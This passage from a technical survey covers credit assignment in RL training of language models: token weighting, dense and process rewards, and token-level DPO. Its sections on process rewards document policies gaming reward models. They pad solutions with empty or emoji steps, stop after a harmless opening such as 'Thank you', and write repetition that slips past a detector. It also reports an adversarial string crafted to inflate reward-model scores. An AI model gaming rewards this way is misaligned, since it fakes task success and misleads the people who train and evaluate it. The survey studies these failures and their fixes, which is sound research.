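Although HAPO and MCPO treat failures differently, both concentrate the update on uncertain positions, MCPO more strongly. The strength of the expected update at a position depends on the sum $c_+ + c_-$, which is larger at uncertain positions under both methods. Suppose half the responses are correct and, in each response, a tenth of the tokens score 1 and the rest 0. Under MCPO the sum is 3.35 at uncertain positions and 1.85 at confident ones, a ratio of 1.8. Under HAPO the ratio is at most 1.22.

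Dividing by the average factor keeps the mean credit of each response equal to its advantage. Without this step, the factors in the same example would average 1.3 in correct responses and 0.925 in wrong ones. Correct responses would then count 1.4 times as much as wrong ones, and filler would no longer cancel between the two.

Weighting tokens unequally can change the size of the update even when the mean credit per token stays the same. Tokens the model predicts confidently have gradients close to zero, so moving credit from them to uncertain tokens makes the update larger. A comparison with uniform credit at a single learning rate therefore cannot show whether a difference in results comes from larger updates or better targeting.

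With MiniCPM5-2B-Base, MCPO reached 36.0% accuracy over six competition benchmarks, compared with 29.4% for GRPO. MCPO beat GRPO in all five pairs of runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the mean gain is 4.1 to 9.0 points. With Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy rose from 23.0% under GRPO to 27.8% under MCPO. All three pairs improved, but with so few runs the gain isn't statistically significant (p = 0.083). The gains were largest, at 11 to 13 points, on problems that GRPO solved in some attempts but no more than 75% of them.

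It is unclear whether better credit assignment caused these gains. MCPO also produced much longer answers, averaging 3,275 tokens on MiniCPM, compared with 1,208 for GRPO, and 3,697 on Qwen, compared with 1,621. Across the ten MiniCPM runs, the correlation between accuracy and answer length was 0.87. The two largest gains came where the GRPO model wrote unusually short answers, of 652 and 831 tokens. The paper acknowledges that it did not test random scores, an entropy score or a length-matched baseline. The results therefore show that MCPO beat this GRPO setup, but not that the choice of which tokens to credit matters.

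### Ranking tokens within a response or across a batch

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, begin with how much there is to distribute. They define the forking value of a position as the average squared advantage of its possible next tokens:

$$\nu_t = \sum_k p_k A_k^2$$

The forking values of the tokens in a response add up, on average, to $V_0(1 - V_0)$, the variance of the pass-or-fail outcome, where $V_0$ is the model's chance of solving the problem. For a problem that the model solves half the time, the total is 0.25. In a 5,000-token response, that averages 0.00005 per token, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.7 percentage points in the chance of success.

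The forking value is also the product of two factors. The fork probability, $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, is the chance that two independent draws of the next token differ. The fork consequence is half the mean squared difference in success rate between draws that differ. For an even choice between "so", with 80% success, and "but", with 20%, the factors are 0.5 and 0.18, and the forking value is 0.09. Four equally likely synonyms with the same success rate have a higher fork probability, 0.75, but a forking value of zero.

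Zhao and colleagues measured both factors, fork probability and consequence, on Qwen3-8B-Base by sampling continuations after several possible next tokens. They ranked the tokens of each response from highest to lowest entropy. The fork probability halved with every 11% of the ranking in correct responses and every 16% in wrong ones. The consequence was roughly constant over the top fifth, except in the top 0.25% (about two tokens per response), where it was six times as high. In correct responses, the top 10% of tokens held half of the forking value and the top 20% held 68%, which leaves about a third outside the top fifth. These results support using entropy to find decisive tokens more strongly than a training gain would, because they measure effects on the outcome directly.

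CreditFilter weights tokens to match the decline in fork probability. A token at rank $q$, where 0 is the most uncertain token of the response and 1 the least, gets the weight

$$w(q) = 2^{-q/\lambda}$$

with $\lambda = 0.10$ in correct responses and 0.14 in wrong ones. A token 20% of the way down the ranking thus gets a weight of 0.25 in a correct response and 0.37 in a wrong one. In correct responses the weight never falls below 0.1, which keeps the average weights of the two kinds of response about equal.

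The rank depends on later tokens, and so possibly on which token the model chose. The weight is therefore not strictly a function of the prefix. In a test on the base model, this dependence was visible only in the top 0.25% of correct responses. Zhao and colleagues also note that their weights minimize the error in estimated credit but do not guarantee an unbiased gradient.

Ranking within each response matters because ranking across a batch moves credit between responses. Suppose a batch contains a confident correct response of 1,000 tokens and an uncertain wrong one of 4,000. A rule that keeps the top 20% of all tokens might select 50 from the correct response and 950 from the wrong one. The wrong response would then have 19 times as many tokens in the loss as the correct one, up from 4 times. HAPO standardizes entropy over a group, so it also moves credit between responses, though only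 within its limit of 10%.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with single runs from the same base model and with the same order of training problems. The scores are averages over three late checkpoints:

| Token weights | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (DAPO) | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |
| CreditFilter | 87.6 | 33.8 | 27.7 |
| CreditFilter, ranked across the batch | 82.6 | 26.4 | 19.4 |
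| CreditFilter, random ranks | 84.9 | 25.5 | 21.7 |
| CreditFilter, reversed ranks | 69.4 | 17.6 | 11.9 |
| Top 20%, chosen across the batch | 74.1 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Top 20%, chosen within each response | 82.5 | 32.2 | 26.3 |
| CreditFilter without damping | 79.2 | 30.4 | 22.8 |
| Damping only | 71.3 | 16.8 | 13.8 |

Damping, a separate part of the method, multiplies the credit of successful responses by the failure rate on the prompt, so problems the model mostly solves contribute less. Without damping, 11–16% of the final model's answers reached the length limit unfinished. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the token weights alone do too little to reinforce the predictable tokens that end a solution. Damping on its own lowered accuracy, so the gain comes from combining it with the token weights.

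Across three runs, each with the training problems in a different order, CreditFilter averaged 86.0 ± 2.5 on MATH-500 and DAPO averaged 78.3 ± 10.7. That gap is only 1.2 standard errors, so it could be noise. The gaps are clearer on AIME 2024 (32.6 ± 4.2 against 22.1 ± 5.0) and AIME 2025 (25.8 ± 3.5 against 16.7 ± 3.2). On both, CreditFilter's worst run beat DAPO's best. CreditFilter trained on 2.1 times as many tokens because its responses were longer, but Zhao and colleagues report that it still leads at equal training tokens.

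If runs vary as much as DAPO's do, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 7 points on AIME 2024 and 4.5 on AIME 2025. The advantage of random ranks over uniform credit is within that range. Applying the top-20% rule within each response instead of across the batch gained 12.9 points on AIME 2024 and 11.4 on AIME 2025, which is harder to explain by chance. This supports the argument about moving credit between responses, though repeated runs would be needed to settle it.

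Weighting tokens can also make updates change the model's predictions more. Zhao and colleagues continued training from three checkpoints of the CreditFilter run for five steps, with and without the token weights. The weighted updates moved the parameters no further than the uniform ones but changed the model's predictions 1.4 to 2.3 times as much. From a DAPO checkpoint, however, the weighted updates changed predictions slightly less than the uniform ones did.

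The best weights may also change during training. Late in the CreditFilter run, the fork probability fell off about twice as fast as at the start in correct responses and half as fast in wrong ones. A version that adjusted $\lambda$ accordingly scored 88.7, 36.7 and 26.8 on the three benchmarks, not clearly different from fixed weights. *Not only where, But when* instead proposes fading the weighting out, by shrinking an entropy bonus or by lowering a mask's threshold until every token is back in the loss. On Qwen3-4B this beat both GRPO and fixed weighting. Fading also has a theoretical advantage, because the last part of training follows the ordinary policy gradient.

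### Several rewards, each with its own tokens

Some tasks have several verifiable rewards, each of which may depend on different tokens. A model that writes database queries can earn one reward for the required format, one for a query that runs, and one for the right result. GDPO, a variant of GRPO, computes a separate advantage for each reward but gives every token their sum. If a wrong comparison sign makes a well-formatted query return the wrong result, GDPO also credits the sign for the format and penalizes the formatting tags for the result.

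Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, developed MRTPO to separate them. For each reward, the model re-scores its finished response twice. One prompt contains the information used by all the verifiers, such as the format rules, an error message and the reference query. The other leaves out the information for this one reward. The distance $q_{k,t}$ between the two next-token distributions measures how relevant token $t$ is to reward $k$. With $\bar q_k$ as the average distance over the response, the token's credit before a final rescaling is

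$$c_t = \sum_k A_k \Big[(1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}\Big]$$

Zhai and colleagues set $\beta = 0.5$, so half of each advantage stays uniform across tokens. The weights for each reward average 1, which preserves each reward's total credit.

Suppose a response has an advantage of +0.5 for format and −1.5 for the result. GDPO gives every token −1. Under MRTPO, a formatting tag with three times the average relevance to format and no relevance to the result has weights of 2 and 0.5, so it gets 0.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 0.5 = +0.25. A wrong comparison sign with five times the average relevance to the result and no relevance to format has weights of 0.5 for format and 3 for the result, so it gets 0.5 × 0.5 − 1.5 × 3 = −4.25. MRTPO is designed to let the combined credit change sign from token to token, while each reward keeps its own sign.

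Re-scoring a response's tokens with an answer in the prompt can measure their sensitivity to wording instead of their relevance. MRTPO reduces this problem by comparing scores under two prompts that differ in one piece of information. Zhai and colleagues tested it on instructions with several constraints, where it is known which part of the response each verifier checks. When a constraint was satisfied, that part held 10–12% of the tokens and received 28–33% of the distance between the two scorings, so most of the distance still fell on other tokens.

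The scores below are averages within each task, with standard deviations over three runs for text-to-SQL and five for the other tasks. The tool-calling scores are for the benchmark's non-live questions.

| Task | Model | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 67.32 ± 1.66 | 68.60 ± 0.15 |
| Text-to-SQL | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 71.55 ± 0.27 | 73.15 ± 0.19 |
| Instruction following | Qwen3-4B | 61.37 ± 0.77 | 62.54 ± 0.32 |
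| Instruction following | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.67 ± 0.77 | 57.36 ± 0.63 |
| Tool calling | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79.30 ± 1.69 | 80.05 ± 1.00 |
| Tool calling | Qwen2.5-3B | 82.42 ± 0.50 | 82.55 ± 1.17 |

The gains for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3-4B are at least three times their standard errors. The other four are within about one and a half standard errors of zero and could be due to chance.

Zhai and colleagues ran a control for MRTPO that MCPO lacks. When they shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response, the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B score fell to 71.03, slightly below GDPO. The gain therefore depends on which tokens get the credit, not just on weighting them unequally. A version that re-scored all rewards together reached 72.56, so giving each reward its own tokens may help a little more.

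Unequal weighting affected training speed much more than final scores. After ten steps of tool-calling training on the 1.5B model, the model trained with MRTPO produced the required format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% for GDPO and 4% for GRPO. A format verifier checks only a few tags, so spreading credit evenly across all tokens heavily dilutes its signal. Zhai and colleagues point out that more efficient training on verifiable rewards also makes it easier to optimize a badly specified reward.

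### Unlikely tokens in correct responses

Uniform credit also reinforces mistakes in solutions that end up correct. Failed solutions containing the same mistake outweigh this reinforcement on average, but if the model rarely makes the mistake, those failures may not appear for a long time. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Tail-Aware Credit Calibration (TACO). TACO scores how unlikely each generated token was relative to the model's predictions at that position, and reduces the positive credit of the most implausible ones. It keeps their weights above zero so the model can still learn useful rare tokens.

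TACO's weight depends on which token the model wrote, so it can reverse the direction of the update. DelTA's weights also depend on the token, but they stay close to 1. Suppose that responses continuing from some position succeed half the time, with credits of +1 for success and −1 for failure, and that a rule halves the positive credit of one rare token. If responses with that token succeed 60% of the time, its average credit is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 under uniform weighting but 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 under the rule. The model then learns to avoid a token that improves its chances of success. Under the rule, the token would become more likely only if responses with it succeeded more than two thirds of the time.

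Such a rule can still help if most implausible tokens are errors. Lou and colleagues report consistent improvements over GRPO-style baselines with four models on eight reasoning benchmarks, and more stable training over long runs. The rule would do harm when a rare token is better than the model's usual choice, and average accuracy may not reveal that harm.

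## Do dense rewards beat an outcome reward, and how are they gamed?

Weighting methods divide one outcome score among the tokens of a response, while dense rewards add new scores for intermediate steps. In the largest controlled comparison, a dense reward made each training update slightly more effective, but it required so much computation that plain GRPO reached higher accuracy with the same number of generated tokens or the same training time. Step scores also let a model earn reward without solving the problem, for instance by padding a solution with empty steps or by writing one harmless sentence and stopping.

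### Three sources of step scores

A process reward model (PRM) reads a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step. Its training labels come from people or from sampling. Human annotators judged each step of the mathematical solutions in PRM800K, a widely used dataset. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu et al., 2024) instead labelled a step correct if at least one of eight sampled continuations reached the right answer. Sampled labels are cheaper but often worse than human ones, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026).

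A step's label can also measure either its correctness or its value, which is its expected contribution to the final answer (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*). For example, restating the problem is correct but may contribute nothing.

Monte Carlo step values need no trained scorer, because they come from the success rates of sampled continuations.

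Implicit rewards need neither step labels nor continuations. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) obtains them from two language models, a trained one $\pi_\phi$ and a fixed reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward for token $y_t$ after prompt $x$ is

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale. Training adds up these rewards over a whole response, converts the sum to a probability with the function $\sigma$, and fits that probability to whether the answer was correct. Scores for single tokens come as a by-product.

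PRIME, the method in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), keeps updating $\pi_\phi$ during reinforcement learning, using the policy's latest responses and their outcomes. It combines the token rewards with the outcome reward in the advantage. PRIME raised the average score of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1%. That figure compares the model before and after reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much the dense rewards contributed.

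*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) identifies a weakness in implicit rewards. Training fits only the total for a finished response, but the method then uses partial sums to score prefixes. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) adds that token-level implicit rewards can fit the training data well but often generalize poorly.

### Which dense rewards leave the goal unchanged?

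Extra rewards can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that never does. It assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds

$$F(s_{t-1}, s_t) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

to the reward for moving from one state to the next. The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and is usually 1 for language models. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the same policies are optimal with and without these extra rewards. They also proved that an extra reward of any other form changes the optimum in some environments.

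With $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate potentials cancel over a response of $T$ tokens:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the prompt, so the extra reward is harmless if the final potential $\Phi(s_T)$ is the same for every finished response. The usual convention sets $\Phi(s_T)$ to zero.

This end condition is crucial for text generation because any dense reward can be written as a difference of potentials. A prefix contains its own history, so the running total of any token-level reward is a function of the prefix and can serve as the potential. *MT-RewardTree* (2025), a paper on machine translation, writes implicit rewards this way, but the form alone guarantees nothing. The total over a finished response must also be the same for every response to a prompt, or rise linearly with the outcome reward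 $R$.

| Dense reward | Total over a finished response | Leaves the optimum unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value differences | $R - V_0$ | yes |
| Sum of process reward model scores | grows with the number of steps | no |
| Score of the worst step | the lowest score | no |
| Implicit reward | $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the whole response | only if this log-ratio depends on nothing but correctness |

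Suppose five filler steps each leave the chance of success at 0.8. Rewarding each step by the change in value gives a total reward of 0, while rewarding each step by the value itself gives 4.

If each token's credit includes all the rewards that follow it, and final potentials are zero, a harmless dense reward makes that credit $R - \Phi(s_{t-1})$. The potential then acts as a baseline, which can reduce noise but doesn't change the expected update, so on average it gives no direction to a model that never finds the right answer. A reward that does help such a model must favour something other than correct answers, and a policy may be able to exploit that.

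### Equal updates, equal tokens, equal time

Singh and colleagues tested dense rewards and a method of choosing prompts in 1,668 runs on six models. For the Monte Carlo reward, they cut each response at five fixed positions and sampled four continuations from each cut. They then added the change in estimated success rate over each of the six segments to that segment's GRPO advantage.

The continuations took up 91% of all generated tokens. With evenly spaced cuts, a continuation is on average half as long as a full response, so twenty continuations add ten responses' worth of text to the one response used for training. A budget of 12.25 million tokens allowed 584 updates of plain GRPO but only 50 with the Monte Carlo reward.

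On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the Monte Carlo reward led by 1.5 points after equal numbers of updates. It trailed by 14.3 points at equal tokens, and by 14.9 in a repeat with twelve new random seeds. Continuations take less time per token than updates because the software generates them in large batches, so the gap shrank to 7.8 points at equal training time. On three sizes of Qwen3, the Monte Carlo reward trailed by 8.0 to 10.0 points at equal tokens.

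Singh and colleagues then tried cheaper estimates. One used fewer continuations, and another used a critic, here a simple regression that predicts success from the model's internal state. The table gives accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B minus that of plain GRPO, in percentage points:

| Dense reward | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
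| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, credit from changes in predicted value | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, predicted value subtracted from the outcome | +0.7 | −0.7 |

Using fewer continuations helped because sampling noise was small, accounting for only 4% of the update's mean squared size with four continuations. The critic's only lead, of 0.7 points, disappeared once the comparison included the time needed to fit the critic.

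These comparisons stop when the faster method runs out of tokens, when training with dense rewards is still at an early stage. A further study therefore gave every method the time plain GRPO needed to spend its full budget, and allowed responses of 768 tokens instead of 380. With four continuations per cut, the dense reward still trailed plain GRPO by 3.3 points. A variant that also trained on the continuations trailed by 5.2 points. With one continuation per cut, the gap was 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. An adaptation of the method by Kazemnejad and colleagues also trailed by 1.1 points.

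Choosing prompts was a better use of computation. For each update, a critic predicted the model's success rate on 24 candidate prompts, and training used the six closest to 50% plus two random ones. For the same number of tokens, this improved Qwen2.5-1.5B by 0.8 points and Qwen3-0.6B by 1.7, but the other four models showed no significant gain with the same mix of problems. Plain GRPO came within half a point of these gains when its initial learning rate was doubled. Many reported gains from token weighting are no larger, so a better-tuned baseline might match them too.

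### High weights, drifting formats and small models

A dense reward can also fail even when its gradient appears to point the right way. In separate runs with a learning rate ten times as high, Singh and colleagues multiplied the Monte Carlo credit by different weights before adding it to the GRPO advantage. Accuracy was within 3 points of plain GRPO's at weights up to 1, but dropped by 12.4 points at a weight of 5.

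Throughout the high-weight runs, the researchers compared the direction of the update with a separate estimate of the accuracy gradient. They first removed from both whatever reweighting whole responses could achieve, so the comparison covered only what the dense reward added. The cosine similarity stayed between 0.969 and 1.000 while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. Token entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58, and the model drifted about 30 times as far from its starting point as it did with low weights.

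Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimizing the reward. A gradient describes only the effect of a small step, and training takes many larger ones. These runs also centred and rescaled the credit using the whole response, so the guarantee for exact value differences doesn't apply to them.

Another problem came from the verifier and affected plain GRPO too. The standard verifier read the answer from a box at the end of the solution, but if there was no box, it accepted the last number in the text. Some models gradually stopped boxing their answers because boxing earned no extra reward. In one study, accuracy was more than 10 points higher under this verifier than under one that required a box in 49 of 408 evaluations. Such drift can bias a comparison in either direction. After retraining with the strict verifier, there was no drift in 2,196 evaluations and no loss of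 accuracy.

The equal-compute results cover models of up to 4 billion parameters, numeric answers and short responses. The 380-token limit cut off 73% of the initial responses, so in every run the model partly learned to finish within the limit. Uniform credit becomes noisier as responses get longer, which might make dense rewards more useful at 20,000 tokens, but finer credit would then require dividing each response at more points.

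The study also did not test some versions of the methods that might work better. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled nine continuations at every reasoning step, used models already fine-tuned on the task, and beat GRPO. Singh and colleagues did not reproduce that setup. Their implicit reward was not a test of PRIME either, because it used the policy itself in place of a separately trained reward model.

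### Adding up scores rewards extra steps

A process reward model scores a finished step in one pass, which takes much less compute than sampling continuations. But a policy can game the model by learning what it scores highly. Gao and colleagues documented the simplest case in 2024. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with an outcome reward of 5 for a correct answer plus the sum of all step scores. Accuracy was 24.9% before training. It rose to 30.6% after training on the outcome reward alone, but fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data with the step scores added.

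The model had learned to write many more steps, and eventually steps that contained only a single word or an emoji. The process reward model gave such steps low but positive scores of 0.12 to 0.20. At 0.12 each, 42 of these steps add up to more reward than a correct answer, and one response reached a return of 146.

Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes. Clip subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero, so steps that score above the threshold get no reward and steps below it get a negative reward. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, so the sum reduces to the first step's score. This removes the incentive to add steps, though it isn't strictly potential-based shaping because the first step's score still counts.

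The invented responses below show how the rules differ. The clipping threshold is 0.8, and the returns leave out the outcome reward.

| Response | Sum | Clip | Delta | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution, five steps at 0.9 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong solution, five steps at 0.9, then 50 empty steps at 0.12 | 10.5 | −34 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| No solution, two vague sentences at 0.95 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

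Even with 5 added for the correct answer, the sum is higher for the padded failure than for the correct solution, 10.5 to 9.5. With that outcome reward, the other three rules rank the correct solution first. Without it, Delta and the minimum both score the vague sentences above a solution, and Clip gives both the same score.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, training with both Clip and Delta reached 31.4% accuracy, compared with 30.6% for the outcome reward alone. The two repairs thus prevented the collapse, but the step scores added little.

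### Taking the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, also blame the summation of scores and propose using the minimum instead. Their method, PURE, treats a solution as only as good as its worst step. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The steps up to the worst one each get the worst step's score because they led to it, and later steps get zero. In practice, PURE multiplies each step's score $r_i$ by a weight proportional to $\exp(-r_i/T)$ and then sums the results as usual. With $T = 0.1$, a step that scores 0.5 above the worst gets less than 1% of the worst step's weight.

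The process reward model gives negative scores to wrong steps, which creates another risk besides padding. In one real response, three planning steps preceded six solution steps, some of them wrong. Summing the scores made the planning more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely, so the model being trained learned to plan without solving anything. Taking their minimum instead made every step less likely, especially the first wrong one.

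With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on summed step scores collapsed at step 25, with or without verified answers. Runs that used the minimum step score instead lasted much longer. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. "Both" means step scores for all problems and an outcome reward for the 10% with known answers.

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward only | Step scores only | Both |
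|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Step scores alone matched the outcome reward, and the runs with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. That figure excludes the compute used to train and run the process reward model. The 5-point gain in the second row is fragile because 4.5 of those points come from one 40-question competition. On Qwen2.5-7B, the gain is spread over four of the five benchmarks. All scores come from each run's best checkpoint.

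Using the minimum only delayed the gaming. At training step 270 of the run with step scores alone, the process reward was still rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Every run that relied on step scores alone ended this way. A process reward model of this kind scores each step from the text before it, so it gives a harmless opening a high score even when no solution follows.

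Verified answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this failure, but others still occurred. In a run with doubled step scores, the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that the verifier accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the outcome reward when a detector flagged repetition barely helped, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

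### Process reward models under attack

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily policies and attackers can exploit two public process reward models. The tests used the last step's score for Skywork's model, which estimates the chance of success, and the lowest step score for Qwen's, which looks for the first error. Neither test summed the step scores.

Rewording a solution changed its score by less than 0.1 in most cases, so style had little effect on scores in ordinary text. The effect of errors was less consistent. Inserting a false assumption lowered the score from Qwen's model by 0.78 on average, but the score from Skywork's by only 0.15. Deleting the question lowered Qwen's score by just 0.07 and Skywork's by 0.20, although there is no way to tell whether a solution answers the question without seeing it.

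The researchers then searched for text that raises the score of wrong solutions. A string of 100 tokens, mostly connectives such as "Therefore" and formatting marks, raised the average score from Skywork's 1.5B model from 0.24 to 0.95. It also raised scores on eight solutions to unseen problems from 0.31 to 0.92. Skywork's 7B model was much more resistant to the attack, and the attack failed on Qwen's.

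Qwen's model resisted that attack, but a policy trained on its reward still gamed it. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5B policy on AIME 2024 problems, with the process reward model's score as the only reward. Within 100 steps, the reward from Qwen's model reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%, because the policy always wrote "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." and stopped. PURE ran into the same failure with a different process reward model.

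With Skywork's 1.5B model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. On unseen problems, training raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording the solutions lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounts for 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395). The other 57% remained after rewording but did not correspond to correct answers.

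The setup favours gaming because a 1.5B model solves almost no AIME problems, so it has little chance of earning reward without gaming the step scores. Step scores are also the only reward here, unlike in PRIME or the best version of PURE. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining step scores with checks of the final answer.

### Where step scores can help

The case for process supervision is strongest on problems that the model almost never solves. If every sampled response fails, GRPO's advantages are all zero. Monte Carlo value estimates don't help either, because the continuations used to compute them also fail. Only a reward that contains outside knowledge about the solution can guide training in that case.

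Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, built such a reward for one AIME 2025 problem. Another language model judged each response and gave increasing credit for reaching each of five intermediate results. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem 3.9% of the time before training, 10.2% after training on the outcome reward and 92.2% after training on the step reward. Some of its new solutions took a different route from the reference solution.

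The experiment shows that a good step reward can improve a model much more than an outcome reward does from the same starting point. But the researchers trained and tested on the same problem and knew its solution when they wrote the reward, so the result doesn't show whether the gain would carry over to other problems. They also trained a copy of the model that they had first taught to avoid the correct answer. Its average step reward rose to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem, so even a carefully built step reward can rise without the model succeeding.

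Building such rewards for a whole dataset is harder. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried using another model as a judge, rules that checked intermediate values, and signals based on entropy. None gave a useful learning signal for any of three model sizes on two datasets, and the designs that looked plausible were specific to one kind of task. Liu and colleagues similarly find across the literature that process reward models are often better than outcome-based ones at choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. When a process reward model only selects among solutions, the policy that wrote them has not been trained to exploit the reward model's errors.

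## How does preference optimization single out tokens?

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, gives every token in both responses the same weight. Researchers have tried to focus it on decisive tokens by building pairs that differ in a single token or by weighting the tokens of ordinary pairs unequally. Both approaches have outperformed plain DPO, but in some experiments most of the gain came from rebalancing the two responses and little from picking particular tokens.

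### DPO as a sum over tokens

For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, the DPO loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \rho(y^+) - \rho(y^-), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\rho$ is the change in a response's log-probability since training began, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the margin $\Delta$ grows. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting point.

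The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, use this to write the margin with a weight $w_t$ for each token:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t} w_t^+ q_t^+ - \sum_{t} w_t^- q_t^-, \qquad q_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

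Standard DPO sets every weight $w_t$ to 1. Differentiating the loss gives each token a credit of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,w_t$, positive in the preferred response and negative in the rejected one. DPO thus assigns credit much as GRPO does with a group of two responses, one right and one wrong. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ shrinks as the margin $\Delta$ grows, so pairs the model already separates well contribute little.

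Equal weights produce length bias because the longer response, which is the preferred one in most pairs, has more total weight. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200. If training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01, the margin grows by 1, although the model has learned nothing about what made one response better. Models trained this way tend to write longer answers, but the effect depends on the data. In Li and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, DPO lengthened answers by about 3% on one dataset and shortened them by about 3% on another.

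Several methods correct only a response's total weight, regardless of what each token contributes. SimPO divides each response's summed log-probability by its length, and also drops the reference model. SamPO randomly samples as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one has. LDDPO reduces the weight of tokens beyond the shorter response's length.

### Pivotal token search

Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 used pairs that differ in one token. Abdin, Aneja and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, call the method pivotal token search. It works in five steps:

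1. Choose questions with checkable answers that the model solves in 20% to 80% of attempts, because pivotal tokens are rare on easier and harder ones.
2. Sample a response, and estimate the chance of success before and after it or any segment of it by sampling continuations (Monte Carlo estimation).
3. If the two estimates differ by less than a threshold, set the segment aside. Otherwise split it in two and test each part.
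4. When a segment is down to one token and still changes the chance of success by at least the threshold, keep that token as pivotal.
5. Use the text before the pivotal token as the prompt, and pair a next token that raises the chance of success with one that lowers it.

Splitting the response takes much less sampling than testing every token. If a 1,000-token response has one pivotal token and each split halves the segment, finding it takes about ten splits. The search can miss tokens whose effects cancel. If one token raises the chance of success from 40% to 90% and a later token in the same segment lowers it back to 40%, the segment looks unimportant.

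The report illustrates this with GPT-4o on a problem about the roots of two cubic equations, using 529 continuations after every token and a threshold of 20 percentage points. The model starts with a 31% chance of success. When it writes "negative", in a sentence about the negative of the product of the roots, the chance jumps from 42% to 93%. A few tokens later, "(a" lowers the chance from 95% to 71%, though the solution still reaches the correct answer. If DPO used the whole solution as a preferred response, training would also strongly reinforce "(a", because the model had given that token a probability of only 12% and unlikely tokens have large gradients.

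A pivotal token is not always a mistake. In one training pair, the model is about to clear the fractions in an equation. The preferred token begins "cross-multiplying" and the rejected one begins "multiplying both sides by". Both methods are valid, but this model succeeds more often with the first.

Phi-4 went through two rounds of DPO, the first mostly on about 250,000 pivotal pairs and the second mostly on about 850,000 full-length pairs that GPT-4o had judged. Abdin and colleagues also tested each round alone:

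| Benchmark | Before DPO | Pivotal pairs only | Judged pairs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
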